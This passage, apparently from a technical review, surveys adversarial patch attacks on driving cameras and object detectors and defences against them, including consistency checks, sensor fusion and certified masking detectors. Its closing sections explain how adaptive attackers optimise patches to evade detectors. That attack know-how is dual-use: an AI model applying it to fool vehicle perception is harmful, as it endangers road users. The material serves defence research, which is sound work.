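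Man and colleagues also tested real vehicles, driving one behind another in a parking garage and on a campus street. They displayed the attacks on a 40-inch screen mounted on the front vehicle or projected them from the dashboard of the rear one. This version of PercepGuard also used the rear vehicle's speed, and it detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed were ordinary pictures of people, shown while both vehicles drove at 2 miles per hour, a plausible walking speed. PercepGuard caught every optimised patch that fooled the object detector, including the adaptive ones. The bounding boxes jittered more in real footage than in simulation, which makes it harder for an attacker to fake a plausible path.

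These results are good, but the real patches corresponded to the smallest size in the simulation, where PercepGuard already did well. The researchers estimated that the largest size would have needed a screen of about 120 inches, costing around $40,000. A printed sheet that large would be far cheaper, but it could show only one pattern, and the simulated attack computed a new one for each frame.

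PercepGuard can't catch an attack that hides an object completely, because it then has no label or track to compare. It is better at catching phantom objects. When the researchers displayed a stop sign on the moving vehicle, PercepGuard flagged it every time the object detector reported a stop sign, because real stop signs don't travel along the road.

In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues also aim to detect misclassification by combining several kinds of reasoning about consistency, while keeping the system fast enough for real-time use. Consistency over time can also reduce false alarms. In *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*, the attacker uses a projector to create ghost images in the camera. The countermeasure looks for a ghost that overlaps a detected object, then uses consistency across frames to discard false alarms. When the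 threshold was set to make the rates of false alarms and missed attacks equal, both were 5% in the worst case.

### Comparing models

A second model can look at the same frame. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two findings match if they have the same label and their overlap is more than half of their combined area. If the object detector reports $N_{\text{det}}$ objects, the segmentation model reports $N_{\text{seg}}$, and $M$ of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matching rates:

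$$C=\frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}}+C_{\text{seg}}}=\frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}},\qquad C_{\text{det}}=\frac{M}{N_{\text{det}}},\quad C_{\text{seg}}=\frac{M}{N_{\text{seg}}}$$

With 10 objects from one model, 8 from the other and 6 matches, $C$ is 12/18, or about 0.67. The detector raises an alarm when $C$ falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues leave its exact value to the user, but note that 0.75 would cause false alarms and 0.2 would miss attacks.

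The main tests used 1,000 images of recorded driving and an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 16/255. They covered 30 pairs of models and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one. Every pair exceeded 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The paper gives no false alarm rate for a fixed threshold, so this result is hard to compare with PercepGuard's.

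Surprisingly, the best pairs were models with similar architectures, even though an attack on one such model usually harms the other too. In one pair, an attack on the object detector cut its AP from 30.2 to 0.18 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models produced different numbers of false objects, with different labels and sizes. The check can therefore work even when both models are wrong, as long as their errors differ.

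A patch that targets one object is harder to detect because the score covers the whole image. Suppose both models find the same ten objects in a street, and a patch then hides one pedestrian from the object detector only. Nine objects still match, so $C = 18/19$, or about 0.95. Clean images averaged 0.91 for one pair of models that Chen and colleagues tested, so no sensible threshold would flag this attack. Scoring each object or each part of the image separately would be more sensitive, but it would also give the models more chances to disagree on clean images.

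In the only physical test, a vehicle with a front camera drove from 50 metres away towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detector. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector failed on the sign but the segmentation model still found it, and the system logged an alert. This shows that an attack can still make the two models disagree after it is printed. But the test used only one sign, and the attacker had not tried to fool the segmentation model.

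Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive attack digitally. Attacking both models at once gave an average agreement score of 0.34, and adding a term that rewarded agreement raised this to 0.52. The AUC was still 0.95 when the attacker gave agreement the most weight. However, the added term compared the models' raw proposals, before duplicate boxes were deleted, and not the score that triggers the alarm. The researchers acknowledge that it could be improved. The attack also tried to ruin the results for the whole image, which makes agreement difficult. If an attacker hides just one pedestrian from both models, they still agree perfectly about everything else and the agreement score is 1.

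### Comparing sensors

Other sensors measure different physical properties. Lidar builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections of laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. A flat sticker changes an object's colours but hardly changes its shape, so if a patch hides a pedestrian from the camera, the lidar should still detect something person-sized on the road. PercepGuard lacks this evidence, which it would need to detect hiding attacks.

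It helps much less with the altered stop sign. As Chen and colleagues note, only the camera can read traffic signs, see the colour of traffic lights or identify lane markings. Lidar can confirm that there is a plate on a pole, but not whether it says "stop" or "45".

Many vehicles already combine data from their sensors, which engineers call fusion, but fusion is normally designed to resolve disagreements into one answer rather than report them. If that answer is wrong, an attack can remain hidden. In late fusion, each sensor has its own model, and the system projects the lidar's boxes onto the camera image and pairs them with the camera's boxes that overlap enough. An unpaired box could trigger an alarm. In early fusion, the system merges the data before any model has identified an object, so there are no separate answers to compare.

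Man and colleagues measured what extra sensors add to a check. They gave PercepGuard the car's own speed, from its speed sensor, and the object's speed relative to the car, which lidar or radar can supply. They then let an adaptive attacker with a 60 by 60 patch control different sensors in CARLA, a driving simulator:

| Sensors the attacker controls | Misclassifications detected | Attempts that succeed without an alarm |
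|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.74% | 24.76% |

The car's own speed helps the network most. When one car follows another at 30 miles per hour, their relative speed is close to zero, so the network can mistake a car with a tall, narrow box for a pedestrian near a stationary vehicle unless it has its own car's speed as an input. Relative speed adds less, because the network can partly infer it from how fast the box grows or shrinks.

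Man and colleagues say the extra sensors raised detection from 85.67% to 99.35%. The lower figure comes from recorded driving and the higher one from simulation, so some of the gain may be due to the different data. In the simulation, the false alarm rate was about 8% with or without the extra measurements. To control all three sensors, an attacker has to coordinate three attacks precisely, and interfering with the speed sensor requires a device within centimetres of the car.

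### Driving models that produce no labels

PercepGuard and the consistency score both need labelled objects. End-to-end driving models turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, so they may not produce labels for a detector to compare. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for this case that uses only the camera images. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views and condenses each image into 64 numbers. One attention layer, which can relate any of its inputs to any other, then compares the cameras, and another compares the current and previous frames. The network outputs one of four labels (normal or one of three known attacks) rather than an explicit consistency score.

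The attacks were blur of the kind sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that create ghost objects. Continuous blur lowered one driving model's score on a CARLA route from 100 to 0.13. The detector identified every attack and raised no false alarms on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in its training.

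A perfect result in simulation is weak evidence that the detector would catch printed patches, because none of the three attacks was a patch and the detector had trained on all three. Comparing cameras may not have been necessary either. A simple measure of sharpness also caught every blurred sample, with false alarms on under 1% of the others, and CyberDet, an existing detector, reached 98.1% accuracy overall. The network may have learned mainly what these attacks look like, in which case it could miss unfamiliar ones. Sahu and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector and left adaptive attacks to future work.

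### Fooling both sides of the comparison

The case for consistency checks is that each one gives the attacker another condition to meet. Let $W$ be the set of attacked images that make the main model err, and $K_j$ the set that passes check $j$. With $n$ checks, the attacker needs an image in

$$W\cap K_1\cap K_2\cap\dots\cap K_n$$

Adding a check can only shrink the set of attacks that pass every check. The checks can also impose conflicting requirements, as when a patch has to change both a car's label and the shape of its bounding box. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, emphasises that physical attackers often can't control an error precisely or sustain it over many frames. A check can detect the resulting irregularities.

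But some attacks can still pass every check. The checks are mostly neural networks themselves, and an attacker who knows them can include them in the optimisation, as the adaptive attacks on PercepGuard did. Adding checks also raises more false alarms. Two independent checks that each flag 5% of clean inputs would together flag almost 10%. A new check is also only guaranteed to reduce the set of attacks that go undetected if it is separate from the old ones. Feeding more sensors into one network, as PercepGuard does, also gives the attacker more inputs to manipulate, which may be why detection was lowest when the attacker controlled all of them.

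Coordinating separate attacks on a camera and a lidar is hard, but a single object can affect both. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which an adversarially shaped physical object made both the camera and the lidar models miss it. Another attack succeeded with false lidar points alone, because the attacker placed them where the lidar would dominate the fused result.

Attackers can also exploit timing. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in recorded driving, a fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In another demonstration, they switched a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, which made a tracker discard the car's track and its history. A similar attack might keep PercepGuard from collecting enough frames to judge an object, although they did not test this.

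There is little evidence on how well sensor fusion protects against attacks. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 of which had been evaluated against a system with sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) surveyed 48 studies in *SoK* and found only 7 that investigated attacks on fusion and 15 that included real-world testing. They also found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether it works. Single-sensor attacks may therefore be less dangerous to a complete vehicle than their success rates suggest, but few studies have measured how well fusion protects against an attacker who plans for it.

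Khan and colleagues tried to show the danger in a simulation by pasting a pedestrian into a camera image and adding a matching cluster of lidar points at the same place. The model, PointPillars, detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car. This is weak evidence because it is a single example, and their own background section lists PointPillars among the models that use only lidar. The false lidar points alone might have produced the detection.

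A consistency check is only as reliable as the description that is harder for the attacker to change. A defence called DetectorGuard strengthens the check by using a second model whose resistance to patches can be proved.

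## Can a detector be guaranteed to catch every patch?

If a defender covers the patch with a grey square, the model's prediction depends only on the rest of the image, so the attacker cannot change it. A consistency check needs a prediction like this. The defender does not know where the patch is, but can cover each part of the image in turn, so that at least one of the covered copies hides the whole patch.

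Nearly all certified detection methods prove that, for a given clean image, every harmful patch up to a stated size raises an alarm.

### The masking proof

Let a mask $M$ be a grid of the same size as the image, with ones in the area to cover and zeros elsewhere. Applying it to an image $x$ gives the mutant

$$x_M=(1-M)\odot x$$

A mask $M$ covers a patch region $P$ if every pixel of $P$ lies inside $M$, or $P\odot M=P$. The defender chooses a set of masks $\mathbb{M}$ so that at least one covers the patch wherever the attacker puts it.

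The detector runs the classifier $f$ on the input and on all its mutants. It returns the input's label if every mutant gets that same label, and ⊥ otherwise.

**Claim.** If every mutant of a clean image $x$ gets the true label $y$, then every patched version of $x$ gets either $y$ or ⊥.

**Proof.** Let the attacker fill a region $P$ with any content $z$, which gives the image $x'$. Some mask $M$ in the set covers $P$. Applying that mask to the attacked image gives

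$$x'_M=(1-M)\odot\big[(1-P)\odot x+P\odot z\big]=(1-M)\odot x=x_M$$

The term with $z$ vanishes because $M$ covers every pixel of the patch. The factor $(1-P)$ makes no difference, because the pixels it removes lie under the mask anyway. The mutant of the attacked image is therefore identical to the mutant of the clean image, and $f(x'_M)=f(x_M)=y$. If $f(x')=y$, the attack has done no harm. If $f(x')\neq y$, the attacked image and this mutant have different labels, so the detector raises an alarm. ∎

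Suppose a single sticker on the altered stop sign makes the classifier label the full image and every mutant but one "Speed Limit 45". The remaining mutant hides the sticker and is still labeled "stop", and that one different label is enough to detect the attack.

Unlike methods that search a single image for traces of a patch, the proof makes no assumptions about the patch's colours, entropy or influence. It also makes none about how the classifier works. The only condition is that the classifier labels every mutant of the clean image correctly, which a defender can check by running the model once per mask, without trying any attacks. The check requires the true label, so the defender runs it beforehand on labelled test images.

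The argument also works for one patch position at a time. Zhou and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that if the mutant that hides the patch gets the true label, the attack cannot succeed undetected, whatever labels the other mutants get. An undetected attack is therefore possible only at positions where the model misclassifies the clean scene with that position masked.

### How many masks it takes

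A mask somewhat larger than the patch covers many possible patch positions at once, so the defender needs fewer masks than the 37,249 positions a 32-pixel patch can take in a 224-pixel image.

Consider one axis first. The patch can start at any of 193 positions, from 0 to 192. With six mask positions per axis, each has to take care of at least $193/6\approx 32.2$ patch positions, so the masks can be at most $s=33$ pixels apart. To cover a 32-pixel patch at each of 33 consecutive starting positions, a mask needs a width of

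$$m=p+s-1=32+33-1=64$$

pixels. The masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last one would start at 165, but it has to move back to fit in the image. A mask that starts at 66, for instance, extends to pixel 129 and covers every patch that starts between 66 and 98. Doing the same along the other axis gives $6\times 6=36$ masks. Each hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch.

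With fewer masks, each mask has to be larger. Two positions per axis leave only four mutants to run, but each mask must be 128 by 128 pixels, which hides about a third of the image. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, going from 36 mutants to 4 cut the time per image from 155 to 20 milliseconds, compared with 4 milliseconds for the classifier alone. Their detector still certified almost as many images, and its false alarm rate rose by about 5%. Their base model handles missing areas unusually well, so performance might drop more with other models.

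### From Minority Reports to CrossCert

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, were the first to build a certified detector of this kind. They slid the mask across the image one pixel at a time and made it two pixels wider and taller than the patch. A 7 by 7 mask then fully covers a 5 by 5 patch in nine neighbouring positions. Under attack, most masked copies may get the attacker's label, but the copies from these nine positions should still get the correct one. The method is named after this minority.

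The detector looks at every 3 by 3 block of neighbouring predictions. In the simplest version, a block votes for a label if all nine predictions agree, and otherwise abstains. If the votes contain two different labels, the detector raises an alarm. In the full version, the detector discards the lowest of a block's nine confidence values for a label, and the block votes for that label if the average of the rest passes a threshold, so that one odd prediction does not make the block abstain.

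An image is certified only if every block votes for the correct label, with no abstentions. Abstentions reduce false alarms, because a few confused predictions on a clean image no longer count as votes for another label. But if a block abstains, an attacker can put the patch there and change all the other votes, so that no vote for the true label remains. McCoyd and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. At one setting, the detector gave 92.4% of clean images the right label without an alarm, but certified only 43.8%. At another, the two figures were 78.8% and 77.6%. The defence was extremely ineffective unless they trained the classifier on partly covered images.

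Sliding a mask pixel by pixel is practical on an image 32 pixels wide but too slow on a larger one. Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) calculated in *ScaleCert* that for a patch covering 2% of an ordinary ImageNet photograph, it takes about 36,481 runs of the model, or 49 seconds on a graphics processor of the time.

#### Fewer alarms

PatchGuard++, published by Xiang and Mittal in 2021, raises an alarm only if some mutant gets a different label with confidence above a threshold $\tau$, where confidence is the probability that the model gives its top label. To keep the proof valid, the condition for a certificate must also be stricter, requiring all mutants of the clean image to get the true label with confidence above $\tau$. If a patch then changes the image's label, the mutant that hides the patch still gets the true label with enough confidence to raise the alarm.

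Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and the number of images that can be certified. PatchGuard++ originally used a network whose features each depend on a small part of the image, and it masked those features instead of the pixels. According to figures Zhou and colleagues collected, it certified 39.0% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch at a threshold of $\tau=0.5$, and 28.0% at $\tau=0.8$.

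#### Fewer masks

ScaleCert reduces the number of runs by pruning the network. Han and colleagues observed that patches tend to produce strong, tightly clustered activity in the first layer. Their method keeps only the strongest 10% to 20% of that layer's activity and discards the rest. A mask over pixels that feed only discarded activity cannot change the prediction, so the detector skips that mask. The detector also merges masks that overlap heavily. This leaves fewer than 100 runs. At one setting, 25 runs were enough and took 219 milliseconds.

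In one comparison, ScaleCert certified 55.4% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, while PatchGuard++ certified 33.9%. But ScaleCert's guarantee is less firm. Han and colleagues acknowledge that rare images may violate their assumptions, and Zhou and colleagues do not count it as a deterministic guarantee. Larger masks save about as many runs without pruning, so later researchers had little reason to accept this weakness.

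#### Models that tolerate gaps

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) changes the model instead of the rule. It uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square tiles and lets each tile draw information from the others through a mechanism called attention. To mask an area, the detector blocks attention to its tiles, so the model works without them. An ordinary convolutional network would instead receive a grey square as input and might treat it as part of the picture.

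The masks have to follow the tile boundaries. With tiles of 16 pixels, a 32-pixel patch can touch at most $32/16+1=3$ tiles in each direction, since it may straddle a boundary, so each mask covers a block of 3 by 3 tiles. An image of 224 pixels has 14 tiles per side, which gives $(14-3+1)^2=144$ positions for the block. Huang and colleagues needed no extra training for this. Their comparison table lists 69.4% of ImageNet images as certified against a 2% patch, though their abstract gives 67.1%.

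ViP, published by Li, Zhang and Xie in 2022, applied the same rule to a masked autoencoder, a transformer first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and certified 74.6%.

Much of the progress since 2020 seems to come from such models rather than from new mathematics. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt PatchGuard++ around a masked autoencoder, it certified 61.4% of images at $\tau=0.5$, up from 39.0%. The proof was the same, but the masking method also changed, so the model may not account for all 22 points. The gain is consistent with the proof, which requires only that the model classify partly covered images correctly.

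#### Two different defences

CrossCert, from 2024, runs two different types of certified recovery method, each designed to return the correct label despite the patch, and raises an alarm if their answers disagree. For some images, it can prove that every patched version gets the right label and no alarm. This guarantee is stronger than certified detection and means an attacker cannot use a patch to trigger alarms on those images. CrossCert certified 64.8% of ImageNet images for detection, fewer than PatchCensor or ViP, and it is much slower because it runs two complete defences.

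### Harmful versions or changed labels

These methods differ in which patched images they are designed to catch. Minority Reports, PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert are meant to catch every patched image that the classifier mislabels ($f(x')\neq y$). PatchCensor and ViP are meant to catch every patched image whose predicted label differs from the clean image's ($f(x')\neq f(x)$).

If the model reads the clean image correctly, then $f(x)=y$ and the two promises are identical. They differ when the model misreads the clean image. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a sign warning of a cliff, which the model misreads as a sign lifting the speed limit. Some mutants disagree, so the clean image raises an alarm. An attacker could add a patch that makes all the mutants agree on the wrong label, so that no alarm sounds and the car acts on the misreading. A promise to catch label changes does not cover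 this attack, because the patch leaves the model's label unchanged.

Huang and colleagues prove their version in one line. If a patched image passes the check, then all its mutants share its label, including the mutant $j$ that hides the patch, so

$$f(x')=f_j(x')=f_j(x)=f(x)$$

The last step requires that the clean image also passed the check. No step uses the true label, so a defender can run the check on images without knowing what they show. But the result guarantees only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

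Even under the stricter guarantee, basic masking almost never helps with misclassified images. Its condition requires the model to misclassify the full image but classify every masked copy correctly. Zhou and colleagues found this in only 1 of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images.

Definitions also differ on whether a clean image can count as certified when the detector raises an alarm on it, and this difference matters more for comparing results.

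### More certificates, more alarms

HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows this. It is designed for images where the model misclassifies a few mutants, such as a German "50" speed limit sign that the model classifies as "100" when a mask covers certain parts. Basic masking cannot certify such a sign, because an attacker can put the patch under one of those masks and try to make the model classify the whole image and all other mutants as "100" too.

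Zhou and colleagues noticed that the model is usually not very confident when it mislabels these mutants, and the attacker cannot change this, because the mask that hides the patch also hides everything the attacker did. HiCert therefore raises an alarm if any mutant's label differs from the full image's or has confidence below $\tau$. It certifies a clean image if every mutant with a wrong label has confidence below $\tau$.

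The proof extends the earlier one. Let $M$ be the mask that covers the patch, so that $x'_M=x_M$, and suppose that $f(x')\neq y$.

- If $f(x_M)=y$, this mutant disagrees with the attacked image, and the detector raises an alarm as before.
- If $f(x_M)\neq y$, the mutant has confidence below $\tau$. Either its label differs from $f(x')$, which causes an alarm, or it agrees with $f(x')$ at low confidence, which also causes one.

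HiCert and PatchGuard++ thus use the same threshold in opposite directions, since HiCert treats an uncertain mutant as suspicious and PatchGuard++ does not.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Every method used the same masked autoencoder and 36 masks, and was tested with a 32-pixel patch (2% of the image area). Without a defence, the model classified 82.5% of clean images correctly. The table below gives the false alarm rate as a share of those correctly classified images, and the other figures as shares of all images.

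| Method | Correctly classified and certified | False alarm rate | Correctly classified, certified and free of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, $\tau=0.8$ | 42.4% | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau=0.5$ | 61.4% | 5.6% | 61.4% |
| Basic masking | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, $\tau=0.5$ | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau=0.8$ | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau=0.9$ | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

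At $\tau=0.8$, HiCert certifies 82.0% of images (first column), which is nearly every image the model can classify correctly. But it also raises an alarm on almost half of the correctly classified images when they haven't been attacked. These images count as certified because no attack on them can go unnoticed, which is easier to guarantee when the detector already raises an alarm on the clean version.

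At $\tau=1$, HiCert certifies every image and raises an alarm on every input. Zhou and colleagues call this case trivial. It shows that the first column alone is not enough to rank detectors when the definition allows alarms on certified clean images.

The last column matches Tramèr's condition for a robust detector, which counts a false alarm as an error. The share of images that meet this condition falls from 69.3% with basic masking to 42.4% with HiCert at $\tau=0.8$. HiCert certifies 82.0% of images at that setting, but 39.6 percentage points of these raise an alarm when clean, which leaves 42.4%.

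No choice of threshold can reverse this. HiCert raises no alarm on a correctly classified image only if every mutant has the true label and high confidence, while basic masking requires only the true label. Every image in HiCert's last column is therefore also in basic masking's last column.

When the model classifies a clean image correctly, basic masking raises no alarm under the same condition that it certifies the image, which is that all mutants get the label $y$. Each such image is therefore either certified or a false alarm, so we can calculate false alarm rates that the researchers did not list. On a collection of German traffic signs, the model classified 97.5% of clean signs correctly and basic masking certified 74.3%. The other 23.2 points must be false alarms, which is about 24% of the signs that the model classifies correctly. A mask 64 pixels wide can easily hide a digit on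 a sign.

In return, HiCert gives fewer wrong answers without an alarm. With basic masking, 6.6% of clean ImageNet images are misclassified and raise no alarm, compared with 1.1% for HiCert at $\tau=0.8$. Of the answers that raise no alarm, 97.5% are correct with HiCert and 91.3% with basic masking. HiCert also certifies about two thirds of the images that the model misclassifies, which basic masking leaves open to attack. This may be a good trade-off for a checkpoint where a person looks at every flagged image, but HiCert reduces missed errors by accepting more false alarms.

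### Attacks on images without a certificate

An image that cannot be certified may still be safe. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every mutant in which the patch is at least partly visible, which a real attacker may not be able to do. McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many of the images they could not certify were safe.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a real attack, which they describe as the first on certified detectors. They took 500 images from each of three collections and optimised patches of 32, 64 and 96 pixels against the base model, with 80 random starts per image and 150 steps per start. They ran the detectors after each step and counted a detector as failing on an image if any patched version got a wrong label without an alarm.

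On ImageNet, basic masking failed on more than a quarter of the images at every patch size. With the 32-pixel patch, the attack succeeded on almost all images that had at least one wrong mutant. The worst-case assumption is therefore nearly accurate for ImageNet, and the missing certificates point to real weaknesses. On the traffic signs, the attack succeeded on somewhat more than a quarter of the images with a wrong mutant, so many of the uncertified signs either were safe or could be broken only by a stronger attack. HiCert failed on less than a fifth of the images in every test. In one comparison, at $\tau=0.8$, HiCert withstood the attack on 94% of images, while basic masking did so on 67.2%.

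The attack was not adaptive. It tried to change the label but did not try to make the mutants agree, so a better attacker would succeed at least as often. However, the 500 images included some that the model already misclassified, and basic masking lets a number of those through even without a patch, so not every failure is a successful attack in the usual sense.

Most of the images that HiCert could not certify even at a high threshold either contained two objects or lost their defining part when masked. In a photograph labelled "flagpole", a mask over the flag left a church in view, and the model classified the image as "church" with confidence 0.96. When a mask hid the dial of a combination lock, the model classified it as a "padlock" with confidence 0.95. These are hardly mistakes, since the masked pictures do show a church and what looks like a padlock.

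Small objects cause the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs by how much of the picture the object fills, and PatchCensor certified 51.0% of the fifth with the smallest objects. When they shrank CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 20 pixels and filled the border, the certified share fell from 88.85% to 66.56%. A distant road sign in a wide camera view is also small, so a system that uses masking would probably have to crop the image to the sign first, and would then depend on whatever finds the sign.

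### What silence proves about a single input

A certificate applies to a clean image from a test set. A car on the road has only the input it receives, and it cannot determine whether someone has tampered with that input or whether the clean version would have earned a certificate. Suppose every mutant is classified as "Speed Limit 45" and the detector raises no alarm. By the masking proof, either there is no patch of the assumed size, or the clean sign is also classified as "Speed Limit 45" when a mask covers the patch's location, but the car cannot determine which is true.

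Huang and colleagues use the certified share of the test images to estimate the probability that a new prediction is correct and safe from attack, provided that new images resemble the test images. This is reasonable for accidents such as dirt on the lens, but less so for an attacker who can choose among many signs and will prefer one without a certificate.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that detection by masking gives no guarantee about individual inputs once the system is in use. Their method does, but it is a form of certified recovery, so it returns a label where a detector would raise an alarm. The guarantee relies on a symmetry. If $x'$ is a patched version of $x$, then $x$ is also a patched version of $x'$, because restoring the original pixels changes only the same region. So if the method would return the same label for every further one-patch change to the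 input, it must also return that label for the clean image.

To prove this for an input that already has a patch, the method has to withstand a hypothetical second patch. It looks for a first mask after which adding any three more masks leaves the label unchanged. If the first mask hides the real patch, the others can handle the hypothetical one. Earlier masking methods for recovery used a fixed number of masks and could never certify an input whose label a patch had changed, because at least one masked copy would get a different label.

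Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from ImageNet. MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the attacked images that fooled the undefended model when the patch was 16 pixels wide, and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, the strongest earlier method of this type, certified none. The attack did not target the defence, but a certificate does not depend on how the attacker made the patch.

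A stricter figure is the share of clean images for which the method can guarantee that every patched version will get the right label and a certificate. It was 38.7% for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel ones. The certificate shows only that the label matches the one for the clean image, so if the model misreads a sign without any attack, the wrong label can still receive a certificate.

### Objects that an attack hides

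Everything so far concerns classifiers, which give each image one label. When a patch hides a pedestrian from an object detector, there is no wrong label to compare with a mutant's label. DetectorGuard (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gives a guarantee for this case by comparing the output of an ordinary object detector with that of a second model that is less precise but harder to fool.

The second model moves a window across the image and decides whether each position contains an object or only background, without naming the object. Each of its internal features depends on a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of them, and the model caps how much any one feature can contribute. One can therefore calculate the least evidence for an object that any patch could leave.

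DetectorGuard then checks whether the boxes from the ordinary object detector account for the evidence. If the second model detects an object where the ordinary detector has reported nothing, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. If the ordinary detector reports an object that the second model does not detect, DetectorGuard accepts the report.

This asymmetry keeps the false alarm rate down. The second model is fairly weak and misses many objects, but the only consequence of a miss is that the object isn't certified. The model causes a false alarm only when it mistakes background for an object. On clean images, the system performed within 1% of the unprotected object detector.

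The certificate applies to one object at a time. For a given pedestrian, the defender calculates how much evidence remains with the patch in each possible position. If the remaining evidence is always enough to trigger the second model, then for any patch of that size, either the object detector still reports the pedestrian or the unexplained evidence raises an alarm.

The guarantee covers only hiding attacks. If a patch makes the object detector report a stop sign that isn't there, DetectorGuard accepts the detection because it raises no alert when a box lacks support. It also misses wrong labels, since the second model distinguishes only between object and background. A car would need other checks for phantom signs, such as the one that flags stop signs moving along the road.

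### Where the guarantees stop

The masking proof holds only if one mask covers everything the attacker changed. The defender has to fix the size of the masks in advance, and the proof does not apply to a patch that no single mask fully covers.

Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the object. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, basic masking certified 71.7% of ImageNet images against patches 16 pixels wide and roughly 47% against patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image. ScaleCert's rate fell from 60.4% for patches covering 1% of the image to 42.7% for those covering 8%. In a physical attack, when the camera halves its distance to a sticker on a sign, the sticker covers four times as many pixels. A guarantee that holds at 20 metres may therefore fail at 10, unless the system first crops the image to the sign.

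Shape matters as well as area. A strip of tape 100 pixels long and 5 pixels wide has about half the area of a 32-pixel square, but a 64-pixel mask can't cover it at any angle. McCoyd and colleagues require the defender to know the shape beforehand. Zhou and colleagues instead used a set of masks for rectangles of any proportion with 1% of the image's area. HiCert then correctly classified and certified 81.1% of all images, compared with 82.0% for a single square of the same area, but its false alarm rate rose from 47.1% to 55.6%.

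For two patches, each mutant needs two masks. HiCert certified 80.2% against two squares with a combined area of 1%, with false alarms on 61.2% of correctly classified images. The number of mutants also grows quickly with the number of patches, since 36 masks can form 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three. For the stop sign with several separate stickers, the defender would need either one mask large enough to hide all the stickers or enough masks to hide each one separately.

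Masking doesn't work when the pattern covers a whole object, such as an adversarial texture on a toy turtle or a patterned shirt. A mask large enough to hide the pattern also hides the object, leaving the model nothing to recognise.

The proof also assumes that pixels outside the patch do not change, which is true when a program pastes a patch into an image file. But a real sticker can cast a shadow, and a bright one can make the camera adjust its exposure for the whole picture. The two mutants in the proof are then only nearly identical. The model should still usually give them the same label, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

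An attacker who knows about masking can exploit these gaps. DorPatch, an attack from 2024, spreads its changes over many small areas of the image and optimises them so that the classifier still gives the wrong label when any part of the image is covered. Every mutant then gets the attacker's label, so a detector that looks for disagreement raises no alarm. In tests against PatchCleanser, a certified recovery method that also relies on masks, DorPatch could make the defence issue certificates for the wrong labels. This does not contradict the proof, because no single mask covers all the changes. But a system that receives only the attacked image cannot check whether the attacker kept to one small square.

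## Do detectors hold when the attacker knows how they work?

Outside certified detection, the evidence that a detector works comes from tests, and a test is only as informative as the attack it uses. An adaptive attacker needs to cause a wrong output without raising an alarm, and usually optimises the patch for both goals in a single objective.

### One objective for two goals

Suppose a detector computes a suspicion score $s(x')$, such as the highest entropy in any window, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Let $L_{\text{err}}(x')$ be a loss that shrinks as the main model gets closer to the wrong output. The attacker then looks for the patch that minimises

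$$L_{\text{err}}(x') + \lambda\,\max\big(s(x')-\tau,\ 0\big)$$

The second term is zero as long as the score stays below the threshold, so it affects the patch only when the detector would raise an alarm. The weight $\lambda$ balances fooling the model against avoiding the alarm. If $\lambda$ is too small, the patch fools the model but triggers the alarm, and if it is too large, the patch avoids the alarm but doesn't fool the model. Attackers usually try several values.

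Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used objectives of this kind to evade ten detectors of small changes spread over the whole image. For some of them they treated the alarm as one more label. Let $Z(x)_i$ be the model's score for label $i$, with $N$ labels in all, and let $D(x)$ be positive when the detector would raise an alarm. The combined model $G$ keeps the first $N$ scores and adds

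$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z(x)_j$$

If the highest score is 8, for "Speed Limit 45", and $D(x)=0.5$, the alarm scores 12, so $G$ outputs the alarm. If $D(x)=-0.5$, the alarm scores 4, so $G$ outputs "Speed Limit 45". This works only when the highest score is positive. Any standard attack that makes $G$ output "Speed Limit 45" therefore fools both the model and the detector. Against one detector, a separate network trained to recognise attacked images of handwritten digits, this succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector.

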